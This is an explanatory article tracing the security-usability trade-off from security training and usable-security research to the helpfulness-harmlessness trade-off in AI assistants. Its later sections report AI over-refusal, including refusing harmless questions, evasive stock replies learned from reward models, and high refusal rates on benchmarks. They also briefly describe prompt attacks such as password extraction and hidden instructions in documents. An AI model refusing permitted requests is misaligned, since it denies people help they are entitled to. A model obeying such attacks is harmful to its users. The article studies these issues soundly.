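# The security, functionality and usability triangle and the trade-off between safety and helpfulness in AI

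## The triangle that security trainers teach

The security, functionality and usability triangle is a diagram that computer security teachers use to explain why protecting a system tends to make it less capable or more awkward to use. Each corner represents one goal, and a point inside the triangle represents a system. The closer the point is to a corner, the better the system meets that goal. Students learn the diagram in the opening module of the course for Certified Ethical Hacker, a credential for people whom organisations hire to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. Researchers who study how people use security tools dispute the lesson, and AI developers have run into a similar conflict when training assistants to avoid harm.

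### The corners and the moving point

Security is how well a system prevents things that should not happen, especially when someone is trying to cause them. Functionality is the set of features the system offers. Usability, called "ease of use" in older versions of the triangle, is how easily the intended users can do what they came to do.

*Security Usability Fundamentals*, a book chapter on designing security software, says that an application has functionality if the things that should happen do happen, and security if the things that should not happen don't. Security is harder to demonstrate. A developer can show that a program prints by printing a page, but to show that it is secure, the developer has to rule out everything an attacker might try.

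People usually read the diagram by imagining the point moving. *Cyber Security Awareness Campaigns* (Bada, Sasse and Nurse, 2019) explains that if the point starts in the middle and moves toward security, it also moves away from functionality and usability. If it moves toward usability, it moves away from security and functionality. The extremes are a very secure system that nobody can use and an insecure system that everybody, including hackers, can use.

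The trainers' drawings carry no numbers, but we can give each system three weights, one per corner, that always add up to 1. A system in the middle has a third of each. A system halfway from there to the security corner has two thirds security, one sixth functionality and one sixth usability. On this reading, a designer can still raise two goals together by reducing the third. For example, a card terminal that only takes payments can be both fairly secure and easy to use. But no designer can raise all three, because the total never changes. That limit comes from the choice of a triangle rather than from observing real systems.

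### Where it comes from

The conflict between security, functionality and usability is older than the triangle. In 1987 Brian Reid warned that whatever is convenient for a programmer becomes convenient for an intruder who takes over the programmer's account. Fraser (1997), in *Site Security Handbook*, told administrators of Internet-connected sites that their security decisions largely determine how secure the network is, how much functionality it offers and how easy it is to use. The handbook has no triangle, but it sets out three trade-offs: services against security, ease of use against security, and the cost of security against the risk of loss.

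In January 2004, Jesper Johansson, a security program manager at Microsoft, described a similar triangle with security, usability and cost as its corners. In *The Fundamental Tradeoffs*, Johansson (2004) used "usable" to cover both ease of use and useful features. He described a meeting at which a customer's staff were stuck choosing between a secure network and a usable one. He told the chief information officer to pick any two of secure, usable and cheap. The officer picked secure and usable, and the discussion moved on to the resources they would need.

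Johansson used IPsec, a set of protocols for protecting traffic between computers, to show how money or effort can make a system both secure and usable. He considered it one of the most useful security technologies available, but also "the poster child for user unfriendliness". Administrators who got past its interface often found it blocking traffic that they wanted, and they had few tools for finding out why. For Windows Server 2003, Microsoft improved its network monitor so that it could interpret IPsec traffic. This made faults much easier to trace and did not require weaker protection. Microsoft had done some of the work that each customer would otherwise have had to do. Johansson compared this to a seesaw, though not an exact one, in which the customer's costs fall as the vendor's rise.

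In Johansson's triangle, a larger budget can improve both security and usability. This conflicts with the other triangle, which has no corner for money, so improving both has to reduce functionality.

The version with functionality as a corner belongs to EC-Council, which offers the Certified Ethical Hacker credential. EC-Council's *Ethical Hacking and Countermeasures*, the outline for version 4 of the course, lists "The Security, functionality and ease of use Triangle" as the second topic of its first module. The copy on an Indonesian university's file server is undated, but its topics include the MyDoom.B worm, which appeared in January 2004, and an attack on a flaw in how Windows handled JPEG images, which Microsoft disclosed that September. In the forum thread *Difference between CEHv5 and CEHv7*, a moderator places version 5 in 2006 or 2007. Version 4 therefore probably dates from between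 late 2004 and 2006.

That is later than Johansson's column, but his triangle did not necessarily come first. EC-Council introduced the credential in 2003, according to the *CEHv11 Brochure*, and an earlier version of the course may have had the diagram too. EC-Council's *Ethical Hacking and Countermeasures Course Outline* (2018), a copy of the outline for version 8, has "usability" in place of "ease of use". EC-Council's *Ethical Hacking and Countermeasures Course Outline* (2019), for version 10, uses the same wording and still lists the topic in the first module.

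Bada and colleagues cite a post by Andrew Waite of 12 June 2010, *InfoSec Triads: Security/Functionality/Ease-of-Use*, rather than Johansson or EC-Council, but the post is too late to be the origin. Other writers label the corners differently. Comvalius, in *Crush the triangle*, recalls opening the security chapter of a 2009 book with "the famous triangle" of security, usability and cost, from which readers were to choose two. Infosecurity Magazine's *The magic triangle of information security* uses security, money and functionality. The triangle has no known inventor and may well have several, since engineers had long used the saying "good, fast, and cheap: pick two", from which Johansson openly borrowed.

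### Why the goals pull apart

Functionality conflicts with security partly because each feature adds something to attack. Johansson wrote that installing an application enlarges a system's attack surface, the set of places where an attacker could try to get in. Fraser made the same point about network services. Each has its own risks, and for some the risk outweighs the benefit, so an administrator may do better to remove them than to try to secure them. The extreme case is Johansson's most secure system, a disconnected computer locked in a safe.

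The second mechanism is that each check adds work for the user. Fraser described it as a ladder. The easiest system to use lets anyone in without a password, and so has no security. Passwords make it a little less convenient and more secure. One-time passwords, which the user reads off a separate device at each login, make it much more secure but even harder to use. The *CEH Official Certified Ethical Hacker Review Guide*, a 2007 study book, gives the example of an office building where a guard at the car park checks the employee's number plate, and the employee then shows a badge at the door, types a passcode to use the lift and unlocks the office with a key. Someone who has come in a rental car, or has left the badge at home, may miss an important meeting. Honest employees have to go through these checks every morning, even though the checks are only useful when an intruder tries to get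 in.

Incentives widen the gap. Fraser noted that software vendors want their products to be simple to install, so the default settings are often as open as possible. Inside an organisation, a network administrator succeeds when people can reach everything they need without thinking about the technology, while a security administrator succeeds by restricting access. Johansson advised giving the two jobs to different people and letting them argue.

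The arguments so far concern security's trade-offs with the other two goals. Very little has been argued about the triangle's third side, between functionality and usability. Extra features can clutter a program, but they can also save the user work, and Johansson saw no need to separate the two goals.

The security corner also has a problem. In *C|EH v7*, instant000, a student taking version 7 of the course, complained that the triangle clashes with the standard textbook definition of security as confidentiality, integrity and availability. The complaint is partly justified, because availability, which Fraser's handbook also counts among the basic goals of security, means that authorised people can use the system when they need it. By that definition, a system that locks out its own users has failed at security as well as usability, so the "very secure system that nobody can use" is partly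 a contradiction.

### Moving along a curve, or replacing the design

Trainers who use the triangle could mean that, among the designs now available, the more secure ones do less or are harder to use. Or they could mean that no better design is possible. An administrator can check the first claim by trying the products on the market, but the second needs an argument that also covers designs nobody has built yet.

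The trainers' own words support only the weaker claim, that the goals tend to conflict. In the review guide, functionality and ease of use decrease "in general" as security increases. Bada and colleagues call the three goals "usually conflicting", and Johansson wrote that making a technology more secure will "probably" make it less usable. The triangle omits these qualifications and shows a fixed total, so all three cannot improve at once. By 2004 the stronger belief was common. Garfinkel (2004) observed in *Keep It Simple* that building computers that are both secure and usable is so hard that many IT professionals think the two goals are antagonistic. A year later, in *Design Principles and Patterns for Computer Systems That Are Simultaneously Secure*, Garfinkel (2005) argued that better design can often improve both.

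Two terms from economics help distinguish these claims. A trade-off curve is the set of best available combinations of two goods, where getting more of one means getting less of the other. A design is a dominated option if another available design is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one.

Suppose a company receives 1,000 e-mail attachments, 10 of which are malicious. Its filter has a strict setting and a loose one. Later a better filter comes on the market.

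| | Malicious blocked | Malicious delivered | Good blocked | Good delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict setting | 9 | 1 | 99 | 891 |
| Loose setting | 5 | 5 | 10 | 980 |
| Better filter | 9 | 1 | 10 | 980 |

As long as the company has only the old filter, it faces a trade-off. Switching from loose to strict stops 4 more malicious attachments and holds up 89 more good ones, or about 22 good attachments for each extra malicious one. That ratio might be acceptable to a bank, but it could be terrible for a newspaper that depends on documents from strangers. Either way, the company can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other, so an administrator who has only ever worked with this filter would find that the triangle matches experience.

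The better filter dominates both settings of the old one. It stops as many malicious attachments as the strict setting while blocking 89 fewer good ones, and it blocks no more good ones than the loose setting while stopping 4 more malicious ones. A company that cares only about these two results has no reason to keep the old filter. After switching, it still faces a trade-off, but on a new curve. The new filter presumably has settings of its own, and tightening it to catch the tenth malicious attachment would probably block more good ones.

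Whether an option is dominated depends on which goals the company counts. Suppose the better filter works by opening every attachment on an isolated machine and watching what it does. That takes computing power, which costs money. Once cost is a third goal, the old filter on its loose setting is no longer dominated, because it is cheaper. This matches Johansson's position that the company can have both security and usability if it pays for them.

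Establishing the second claim requires showing that no filter, however expensive, can perform better than a certain limit. For example, if a malicious attachment is identical to a good one in everything that a filter can examine, the filter has to treat the two alike, so no filter working from that information can block all 10 malicious attachments and none of the good ones. This argument depends on what the filter can observe, so it can't be made by comparing the strict setting with the loose one.

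People similarly claim that training an AI assistant to avoid harm makes it less helpful. Helpfulness is how well a model's answers serve the user's purpose, and harmlessness is how well the model avoids answers that would harm the user or others. Just as a strict filter blocks good attachments, an assistant can over-refuse, which means declining a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, it might turn away someone who asks how to kill a frozen program. As before, the claim could mean either that current training methods force this trade-off or that every possible method would.

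## What usable-security research found

Researchers who dispute the triangle mostly agree that secure systems are often awkward to use, but they deny that secure systems have to be. Many add that awkwardness makes a system less secure. The idea goes back to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight principles for designing protection. The last, psychological acceptability, was that an interface should be so easy to use that users "routinely and automatically apply the protection mechanisms correctly", and that the mechanisms should match the user's picture of what needs protecting, because people make mistakes when the two differ. Few security researchers followed this up until the late 1990s.

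### Rules that people work around

In *Users Are Not the Enemy*, Adams and Sasse (1999) studied how employees handled their passwords. They collected 139 responses to a web questionnaire, about half of them from one technology company, and then interviewed 30 people at that company and a construction firm. The technology company wanted to know why resetting forgotten passwords cost so much.

The employees had too many passwords and had to change them too often. One said that he wrote his down because he had to change it every month. Others chose simple passwords, or a series such as name1, name2, name3. The series were meant to be easier to remember, but similar passwords are easy to confuse, so people ended up writing those down too. Half of the respondents said they wrote passwords down in some form, and the other half left the question blank.

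Rules that clashed with the way people worked had similar effects. The technology company required individual passwords for work that teams did together, partly so that it could trace each action to one person. Employees shared them anyway. One admitted using colleagues' passwords for certain transactions so that the colleagues would be blamed if anything went wrong. Adams and Sasse concluded that a rule that appears to strengthen security can weaken it in practice, and that each workaround also lowers people's respect for the other rules.

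The argument depends on how many people work around a rule and how much damage that does. Suppose attackers obtain 40 of a company's 1,000 passwords each year. A new rule cuts the risk to 1% for employees who follow it, but raises it to 10% for those who get round it with a predictable pattern. If everyone complies, the company loses 10 passwords a year. If only half comply, it loses 55, more than the 40 it would lose without the rule. The rule increases losses if more than a third of employees work around it.

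Adams and Sasse recorded what people said about their password habits, but did not measure how many accounts attackers broke into. A password on paper in a locked drawer, for example, may be quite safe from an attacker on another continent. Their study shows that workarounds are common and explains why people resort to them, but it doesn't show that every burdensome rule makes security worse.

Later research found the same behaviour elsewhere. *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, a 2021 hospital study, listed shared login details among 11 workarounds. None of the physicians interviewed admitted to sharing theirs, but support staff had seen physicians do it, so self-report surveys may understate the problem. Sometimes people abandon the tool instead. Police officers testing a handheld fingerprint reader had to log in by scanning a fingerprint and entering a user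 ID and password on a tiny keyboard that hid what they typed. They often needed three or four attempts, and most stopped using the device in the field. In the triangle's terms, the security check reduced the device's usability so much that most officers lost its functionality in the field too.

People will also take only so much trouble over security. *Costs and benefits of authentication advice* (2020) suggests treating users and organisations as having a fixed amount of effort to spend on it. On that view, a useless rule does harm even when people obey it, because it uses up effort that a better rule needed. Sasse (2017), in *Protect what people value*, listed "strong" passwords, browser certificate warnings and distorted-text CAPTCHAs among the measures that had taken up users' time for little discernible benefit.

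### Finding out what the user wants

In 2004 Ka-Ping Yee, a doctoral student at Berkeley, argued that much of the conflict between security and usability comes from adding security to a nearly finished product. By then, developers can do little except add settings and warning prompts, which interrupt people. When developers add usability late, the quick fixes are to hide security decisions or choose lax defaults, which weakens security.

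Yee also explained the conflict more precisely. Security restricts actions whose results the user does not want, and usability makes it easier to take actions whose results the user does want. These goals conflict only when the computer can't determine which results the user wants, so it has to guess or ask.

Yee used the term "security by admonition" for systems in which the computer asks the user whether to allow what a program is trying to do. Most of these prompts concern harmless actions, so people learn to dismiss them. In the alternative, "security by designation", the computer infers permission from something the user does anyway. For example, a word processor normally has access to all of a user's files, so a virus inside it does too. Under Yee's proposal, the program would start with access to none of them. When the user picked a letter in the usual "open file" window, the operating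 system would give the program access to that letter only. The user would open files the same way as before, but a virus could no longer read the rest of the disk.

Researchers at HP Labs were building a version of this for Windows, called Polaris. Of the 24 people who had tried it, 20 found it comfortable enough for daily work. That is encouraging for an early prototype, but it doesn't show how well Polaris stopped attacks.

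Yee acknowledged the method's limits. A disk-search tool needs access to every file, so having the user pick files one at a time doesn't help. Phishing, in which a fake message or website tricks people into giving up their passwords, is harder still. If someone clicks a link to paypai.com, the computer can't determine whether they meant to go to paypal.com. Yee also set aside disagreements about what a system should allow, which a better interface cannot settle. For example, music distributors may want to restrict copying while listeners don't.

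A team at the Palo Alto Research Center, including Dirk Balfanz, tested the broader claim on its own wireless network. The team wanted to give about 200 users digital certificates, which are files that prove a user's identity to the network. Certificates offered stronger protection than a shared password, but each user had to request one, install it and configure the laptop to use it.

The researchers could do this in a couple of minutes and expected others to find it fairly simple. They then watched eight people try, all with advanced degrees, typically doctorates in computer science or related subjects. The participants took 140 minutes on average to complete 38 steps, each requiring a decision or an action. Almost all of them printed the instructions, and even those who had meant to understand the process soon gave up trying to and followed the steps mechanically. Many called it the most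 difficult computer task that the centre had ever set them. Some security researchers suggested that the results must be wrong.

The team then redesigned enrolment but kept the certificates. A user took the laptop into a locked room and pointed it at an enrolment station. The two machines exchanged identifying information over a short-range infrared link and used it to set up a secure wireless connection, through which the laptop requested its certificate from the same issuing authority as before. A small program installed the certificate and changed the settings. Adding a device now took four steps and an average of 1 minute 39 seconds, about 85 times faster than the manual method. Users were also more satisfied, and the system administrators, who knew the old procedure well, switched to the new one.

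For this network, almost all of the work in the old procedure had added no security. The old procedure was harder to use than the new one and no more secure, so it was the worse option on those two criteria alone. Eight people are too few to estimate an average precisely, but the gap is so large that this conclusion doesn't require a precise estimate.

The result is harder to generalise because the new design relied on physical access to a locked room to decide who could join. An administrator had to check the user's badge and open the door, which suits an office but doesn't help an employee who works in another city. The redesign also took expert effort to build, which falls under cost, the third corner of Johansson's triangle.

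### Better password rules

The usual password rule asks for at least eight characters, including uppercase and lowercase letters, digits and symbols, and rejects dictionary words. In 2014 Richard Shay and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared it with seven rules that demanded longer passwords. Each of the 8,143 online participants created a password under one of the eight rules and was asked to return a couple of days later to enter it again. The researchers measured how much trouble people had creating and remembering the passwords, and used cracking software to estimate how easily an attacker could guess them.

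Several rules that required longer passwords beat the usual rule on both strength and ease of use. One of them required at least 12 characters from three of the four character types. None of the longer-password rules beat another on both measures. An administrator could improve both by dropping the usual rule, but would still face a trade-off in choosing its replacement.

In 2016 the same group published a larger report covering 15 password rules and more than 20,000 participants, and again found rules that were both stronger and easier to use than the usual one. The participants were not protecting accounts that mattered to them, so the results are more reliable for ranking the rules than for predicting how many real passwords an attacker would guess.

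Official advice has moved in the same direction. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets rules for federal agencies, and many other organisations follow them. Its current password guideline, SP 800-63B revision 4 (2025), requires at least 15 characters for a password that is the only thing protecting an account, or eight if the user also needs a second proof of identity, such as a code from a device. The service must check new passwords against a list of common and compromised ones and let people use password managers. It must not require a mixture of character types or regular password changes, but it must force a change when there is evidence that someone has stolen a password.

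NIST's guideline goes further than the experiments by forbidding rules that require a mix of character types. The 12-character rule that did well at Carnegie Mellon still required three types. NIST now relies on length and the list of bad passwords instead.

In Britain, the university's submission to the REF, the national research assessment, credits work by Sasse and colleagues with shaping government password guidance. But organisations don't always adopt such advice. *When User Needs Meet Power* (Parkin, 2025) reports that some made forced password changes less frequent but refused to abolish them. Parkin's explanation is that researchers assume everyone wants ease of use, while the manager who has to pay for a change may have other priorities. Fewer helpdesk calls may persuade that manager when users' convenience does not. Bad rules can therefore survive long after researchers have found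 better ones, leaving employees with a trade-off that their employer could have avoided.

### Signing in without a password

Even a long password doesn't protect an account if its owner types it into a fake website. Passkeys remove this risk by replacing the password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The website stores the public key, and the private key stays on the user's device or in an encrypted store shared among the user's devices. To sign in, the user unlocks the device with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. The device then signs a random message from the website with the private key, which proves that the device has the key without revealing it.

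Each passkey works only with the web address for which the user created it. A passkey for paypal.com won't work at paypai.com, however convincing the page looks. The passkey therefore supplies the information that was missing in Yee's phishing example, namely which site the user meant to visit. NIST classes this kind of sign-in as resistant to phishing for this reason, and says that passwords are not.

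Passkeys also seem to be easier to use. In October 2025 the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the standard, published figures from companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Sign-in attempts with passkeys succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 63% for other methods, and took 8.5 seconds on average instead of 31.2. Microsoft had reported a wider gap that May, with success rates of about 98% for passkeys and 32% for passwords. These companies promote passkeys. Part of the difference may also be due to the users, since people who have set up a passkey may be more comfortable with technology, but this effect would have to be large to reverse the result.

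Recovery remains difficult when someone loses every device that holds the key. If the passkey is backed up to an Apple or Google account, the user can restore it, but anyone who takes over that account may be able to do the same. If the website sends a recovery link by e-mail or a code by text message, an attacker can target the link or code instead of the passkey. A website that offers no recovery will permanently lock out some rightful owners. *Distributed Security* (2026) makes the general point that convenient recovery mechanisms may undermine security guarantees. The website has to decide whether someone without the key is the owner, and the more proof it demands, the more owners it will turn away.

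### What the "myth" is

By 2016 some researchers were calling the trade-off a myth. Angela Sasse, Matthew Smith, Cormac Herley, Heather Lipford and Kami Vaniea discussed it in *Debunking Security-Usability Tradeoff Myths* (2016). In the same issue of the magazine, Schneier (2016) argued in *Security Design* that "either/or" thinking produces systems that are neither usable nor secure. One of his examples was a website that makes people create a password they will use twice a year. They forget it and click "I forgot my password" each time, so the account is only as safe as their e-mail. He preferred measures that work whatever the user does, such as automatic updates, or opening a Word file in Google Docs, where malicious code in the file can't reach the user's computer.

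Calling the trade-off a myth need not mean that the goals never conflict. In a later guide for software developers, *Eight Lightweight Usable Security Principles for Developers*, Gorski, Lo Iacono and Smith (2023) describe the myth as the belief that security and usability are incompatible. They also concede that more security often means more work for the user, and that security may have to come first in some critical systems. Both the researchers and the trainers therefore expect conflicts, but the researchers expect better design to remove many of them.

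Encrypted messaging still has a conflict between security and usability. To send a message that only the recipient can read, the sender needs the recipient's public key. The two people can exchange keys themselves, which is laborious, or the messaging company can keep a directory of keys. The directory is much easier to use, but a dishonest company could hand out a false key and read the messages.

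Wei Bai and colleagues put this choice to 52 people in *An Inconvenient Trust* (2016). The participants tried both methods for encrypted e-mail, and the researchers explained the risks of each. Most participants understood that exchanging keys by hand was more secure overall, but thought the directory was secure enough for many everyday purposes. The sensible choice depended on what a person was sending and who might want to read it.

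Users' impressions are weaker evidence when nobody has explained the risks, because people who take effort as a sign of security will report a trade-off whether or not there is one. *Sounds Good?* (2024), which compared two tools for exchanging contact details securely, found that some people trusted the simpler tool less because it was simple. One participant thought the other tool felt more secure because "you enter so many things". The same belief may have influenced participants in *Usability of Token-based and Remote Electronic Signatures* (2025), who found it easier to sign documents through a remote service but felt safer with a physical device that took longer to set up.

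Gorski and colleagues defend the directory because people use it. Encryption that needs no effort has protected the messages of billions of people, while older e-mail tools, which made users manage keys manually, reached very few. They also describe a way to recover some of the lost security. The messaging app Signal looks up keys automatically but lets any two users compare a "safety number" to check that nobody has substituted a false key. Most people never do this, but enough experts do that a company tampering with everyone's keys would probably be caught. A company that deceived a single user who never checks might not be.

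## Training AI assistants to be both helpful and harmless

A prompt attack is a message written to make a language model depart from the job its developer gave it, for example by revealing a secret. Developers can block suspicious messages, but they then block some honest ones too. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, cite a 2014 work by Garfinkel and Lipford for this trade-off in ordinary computer security and carry it over to language models. They score each defence with a weighted sum:

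developer's score = (1 − w) × security + w × user utility

A developer can measure security as the share of attackers who never succeed, and user utility as the share of honest sessions in which the defence blocks nothing. A defence's overall score is a weighted average of the two, with weight w on utility and 1 − w on security. The developer sets w between 0 and 1, with a higher value if honest users' convenience matters more. Suppose a strict defence stops 90% of attackers and leaves 80% of honest sessions alone, while a loose one stops 70% and leaves 98% alone. The strict defence scores slightly higher when w is 0.5 (0.85 to 0.84), but the loose one scores higher when w is 0.8 (0.92 to 0.82).

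Unlike the triangle, this formula doesn't fix the total, so a better defence can raise both security and user utility.

Pfister and colleagues collected 279,000 attacks through Gandalf, an online game in which players try to get a model to reveal a password. They found that a defence placed in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, can make answers worse without blocking any messages, so counting blocked messages understates how much defences reduce usefulness. They also found that the balance between security and usefulness can be improved by combining several defences, taking a user's earlier messages into account, and restricting the application to a narrow subject. Restricting the subject reduces functionality, much as the card terminal did.

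### How far the comparison goes

Pfister and colleagues weigh two goals, as do the studies of helpfulness and harmlessness below, and none of them maps the triangle itself onto AI. The closest three-way version comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistants and wants its models to be helpful, honest and harmless. In Stanford eCorner's *Balancing AI Priorities* (2024), Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, recalled an early Claude that would decline to name the first US president and offer a link to a harm-prevention website. She said the company trades the three goals off against one another while trying to improve all of them. An educational tool for young children might need a very harmless model, while a model that screens harmful content for a website has to be able to read it.

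Harmlessness corresponds to security in this comparison, because both are about preventing what should not happen. Helpfulness covers both functionality and usability. An assistant that won't discuss medicines lacks a feature, and one that adds three warnings to every answer is tiresome to use. A model that refuses every request is harmless but useless, just as a disconnected computer locked in a safe is secure but useless.

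A login rule usually protects the person it inconveniences. An employee who types a long password wants to keep intruders out of the account, and once the system has established who the employee is, it can do what the employee asks. The main difference with an AI assistant is that the person making the request may be the attacker. Yee's remedy for the conflict between security and usability was to work out what the user wants and allow it, but this fails if the user wants instructions for making a poison.

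A model may not be able to tell from a request alone whether it should answer. A dual-use request is one whose answer could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, such as a question about a weakness in a computer system. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that whether an answer is harmful can depend on who receives it, and that the model can't see who is asking. In their example, a user asks for a post promoting militaristic aggression, is refused, and then asks for one encouraging a strong national defence. The reworded request would look innocent if it came from someone else.

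Login rules also protect colleagues and customers, and harmlessness training is partly meant to protect the user, so the difference isn't absolute. In some prompt attacks, the user is the victim, as with an infected attachment, because the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an honest user asks the model to read. But the argument that burdensome rules weaken security because people work around them applies poorly to direct requests. An honest user who rewords a refused question does no damage, unlike an employee who shares a password.

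An administrator can write down a password rule and change it, but developers teach an assistant much of its behaviour through examples. What it learns to treat as harmless therefore depends on which examples they collect.

### One reward model, two sets of choices

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues), published by Anthropic in April 2022, was an early attempt to measure the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model that offered two answers at each turn. In one task, they asked for help with any text-based job and picked the more helpful and honest answer. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and picked the more harmful answer. The initial dataset had about 44,000 comparisons from the helpfulness task and 42,000 from the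 attack task.

The team used both sets to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. Training raises the score of the better answer above that of the worse one. In the helpfulness task the better answer was the one the workers chose, and in the attack task it was the one they passed over. The difference between two scores gives a prediction:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

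When the reward model gives two answers equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being the one a person prefers. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The assistant then practised writing answers, and the training made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The assistant learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, whether or not the developers intended it.

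Evasive replies scored highly on the attack prompts. To do very well, an assistant probably only had to recognise a harmful request and reply "I can't answer that", which is easier to learn than being useful. Many early versions gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

Bai and colleagues traced this partly to how they collected the data. Workers in the attack task always continued with the more harmful answer, so their conversations became steadily more harmful. The reward model learned from this data what to avoid, but the data contained few examples of a very good reply to a harmful request, such as one that explains the objection and tries to talk the person out of it. The team partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, and recommended that others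 have workers choose the best answer instead.

To measure the conflict directly, the team trained reward models on mixtures of 42,000 comparisons, ranging from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data. They then tested how often each model picked the better answer in pairs it had not seen. Models trained on only one kind of data did far worse on the other kind than random guessing, which would be right half the time.

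A score below chance means that the model picks the wrong answer more often than it would by guessing. If someone asks for help planning a bank robbery, the more helpful answer is also the more harmful one, so a reward model trained only on helpfulness picks the wrong answer. This shows that neither standard works if a model applies it to every request, but a model could still satisfy both by learning to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Reward models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data scored well on both.

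Larger models were better at learning to be both helpful and harmless. When the researchers gave the harmlessness data ten times as much weight in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model, which had 13 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and by 1.5% in the largest, which had 52 billion. The researchers suggested that larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. Training for helpfulness and harmlessness also lowered small models' scores on standard language tests but maintained or raised large models' scores. They warned that studying only small models could be misleading.

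### Training without the reward for evasion

In December 2022 Anthropic tried to remove the evasiveness. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) replaced human judgements of harm with a short list of written principles. A model criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers according to these principles, and the researchers trained an assistant on the rewritten answers. A model then compared pairs of the assistant's answers and picked the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers trained a new reward model on these choices and on human choices about helpfulness.

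The resulting assistant was "virtually never evasive". It still declined to help with unethical requests, but explained why. Crowdworkers judged it less harmful than the earlier assistants at a given level of helpfulness. In the terms used for the e-mail filters, the new method shifted the trade-off curve rather than just moving along it. A trade-off still remained, as a version that reasoned step by step when comparing answers seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the version that didn't. Too much training also brought back a milder form of the old problem, with harsh replies or stock phrases telling users they were valued and cared for.

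The comparison somewhat favours the new method. In the earlier experiment, the workers only judged which answer was more harmful. For the new tests, the researchers told them to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The older assistants had been trained under instructions that rewarded evasion, but the workers now penalised it, so part of the improvement comes from the change in instructions. This also means that part of the original conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness came from treating a blank refusal as the ideal harmless answer.

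### Counting the refusals

Neither experiment measured how often assistants refuse safe questions that sound dangerous. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures this with 250 such questions, including where to buy a can of coke and how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. It also includes 200 unsafe questions with similar wording, because a model that answers everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

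Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Without the system prompt, the figures fell to 14% and 15.6%. A model from the French company Mistral refused almost none of the safe questions but answered even the most unsafe ones. Adding a protective system prompt made it safer, but it then fully or partly refused about 19% of the safe questions.

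Those two models fit the idea of a trade-off, but OpenAI's GPT-4 did much better. It fully refused 6.4% of the safe questions and partly refused 2%, while refusing all but one of the 200 unsafe ones. Llama 2 with its original prompt refused, at least in part, 128 more safe questions than GPT-4 and at most one more unsafe question, so its extra caution gained almost nothing on this test. Röttger and colleagues blamed the refusals of safe questions on oversensitivity to particular words, which better training can reduce. But their unsafe questions were single plain sentences, not intended as a full test of safety, and Llama 2's caution might have helped more against determined attackers.

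XSTest soon became too easy. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) noted in *OR-Bench* that a newer Llama model answered nearly all of its safe questions properly. They built a much larger test of 80,000 prompts. One language model rewrote harmful requests into harmless ones that still sounded suspicious, and three others voted on whether the results were safe. They also made a set of about 1,000 hard prompts, which several leading models had refused, and a set of 600 harmful prompts.

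Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the hard safe ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Claude models were the safest and refused the most safe prompts, while Mistral models accepted most prompts of both kinds. Later versions of GPT-3.5 refused fewer safe prompts than earlier ones but were also less safe, which looks like movement along a trade-off curve. Larger models did not consistently balance safety and helpfulness better, unlike Anthropic's larger reward models.

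The correlation is strong evidence that developers in 2024 faced a trade-off. It can't show that the trade-off was unavoidable, since it covers only models that already existed. Cui and colleagues found that newer models typically refused fewer safe prompts than their predecessors. The hard set may also exaggerate the correlation. The researchers estimated that up to about 2% of the prompts that passed the vote were harmful. Models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts, so the hard set, chosen because models refused its prompts, may contain a larger share of them, and refusing them is not a mistake.

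### Inside the reward models

Refusal rates show how models behave but not why. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) looked for the cause inside reward models trained on Anthropic's 2022 data, which other developers still use widely. They started with six small language models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. From each, they trained one reward model for helpfulness, one for harmlessness and one for both. They did this three times, which produced 54 reward models.

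The mixed models often did worse than the specialised ones. To measure the loss, the researchers took the test questions that at least one of the two specialised models got right and calculated the share that the mixed model also got right, which they called retention. For example, if the specialised models between them get 90 questions right and the mixed model gets 56 of those, retention is 0.62. Average retention was 0.62 on harmlessness tests and 0.57 on helpfulness tests.

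These figures make the mixed models look worse than they are, because at least one of two one-sided models can be right on nearly every question. The average scores on questions taken from XSTest show the problem. A reward model is right on these questions if it scores a refusal higher than an answer when the question is unsafe, and an answer higher than a refusal when it is safe.

| Training data | Correct on unsafe questions | Correct on safe questions |
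|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% |

For almost every question, the harmlessness models favoured refusing and the helpfulness models favoured answering. Only the mixed models did reasonably well on both kinds of question, although they lost some accuracy on each. A developer who needs one reward model for all requests would choose a mixed one.

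Tanwar and Atanasova then examined the models' neurons, the units in a network that respond more or less strongly to each input. They selected the most active tenth in each specialised model. Of all the neurons selected in either model, about half were selected in both, compared with 30% for neurons picked at random from the same layers. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons in only one group lowered it by at most about one point.

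Helpfulness and harmlessness could share neurons without conflicting, since both might depend on the same understanding of language. To check, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialised model into the mixed one. On harmlessness tests, activity from the two specialised models tended to push the mixed model's results in opposite directions, which supports the idea that the goals compete for the same neurons. On helpfulness tests, there was almost no pattern.

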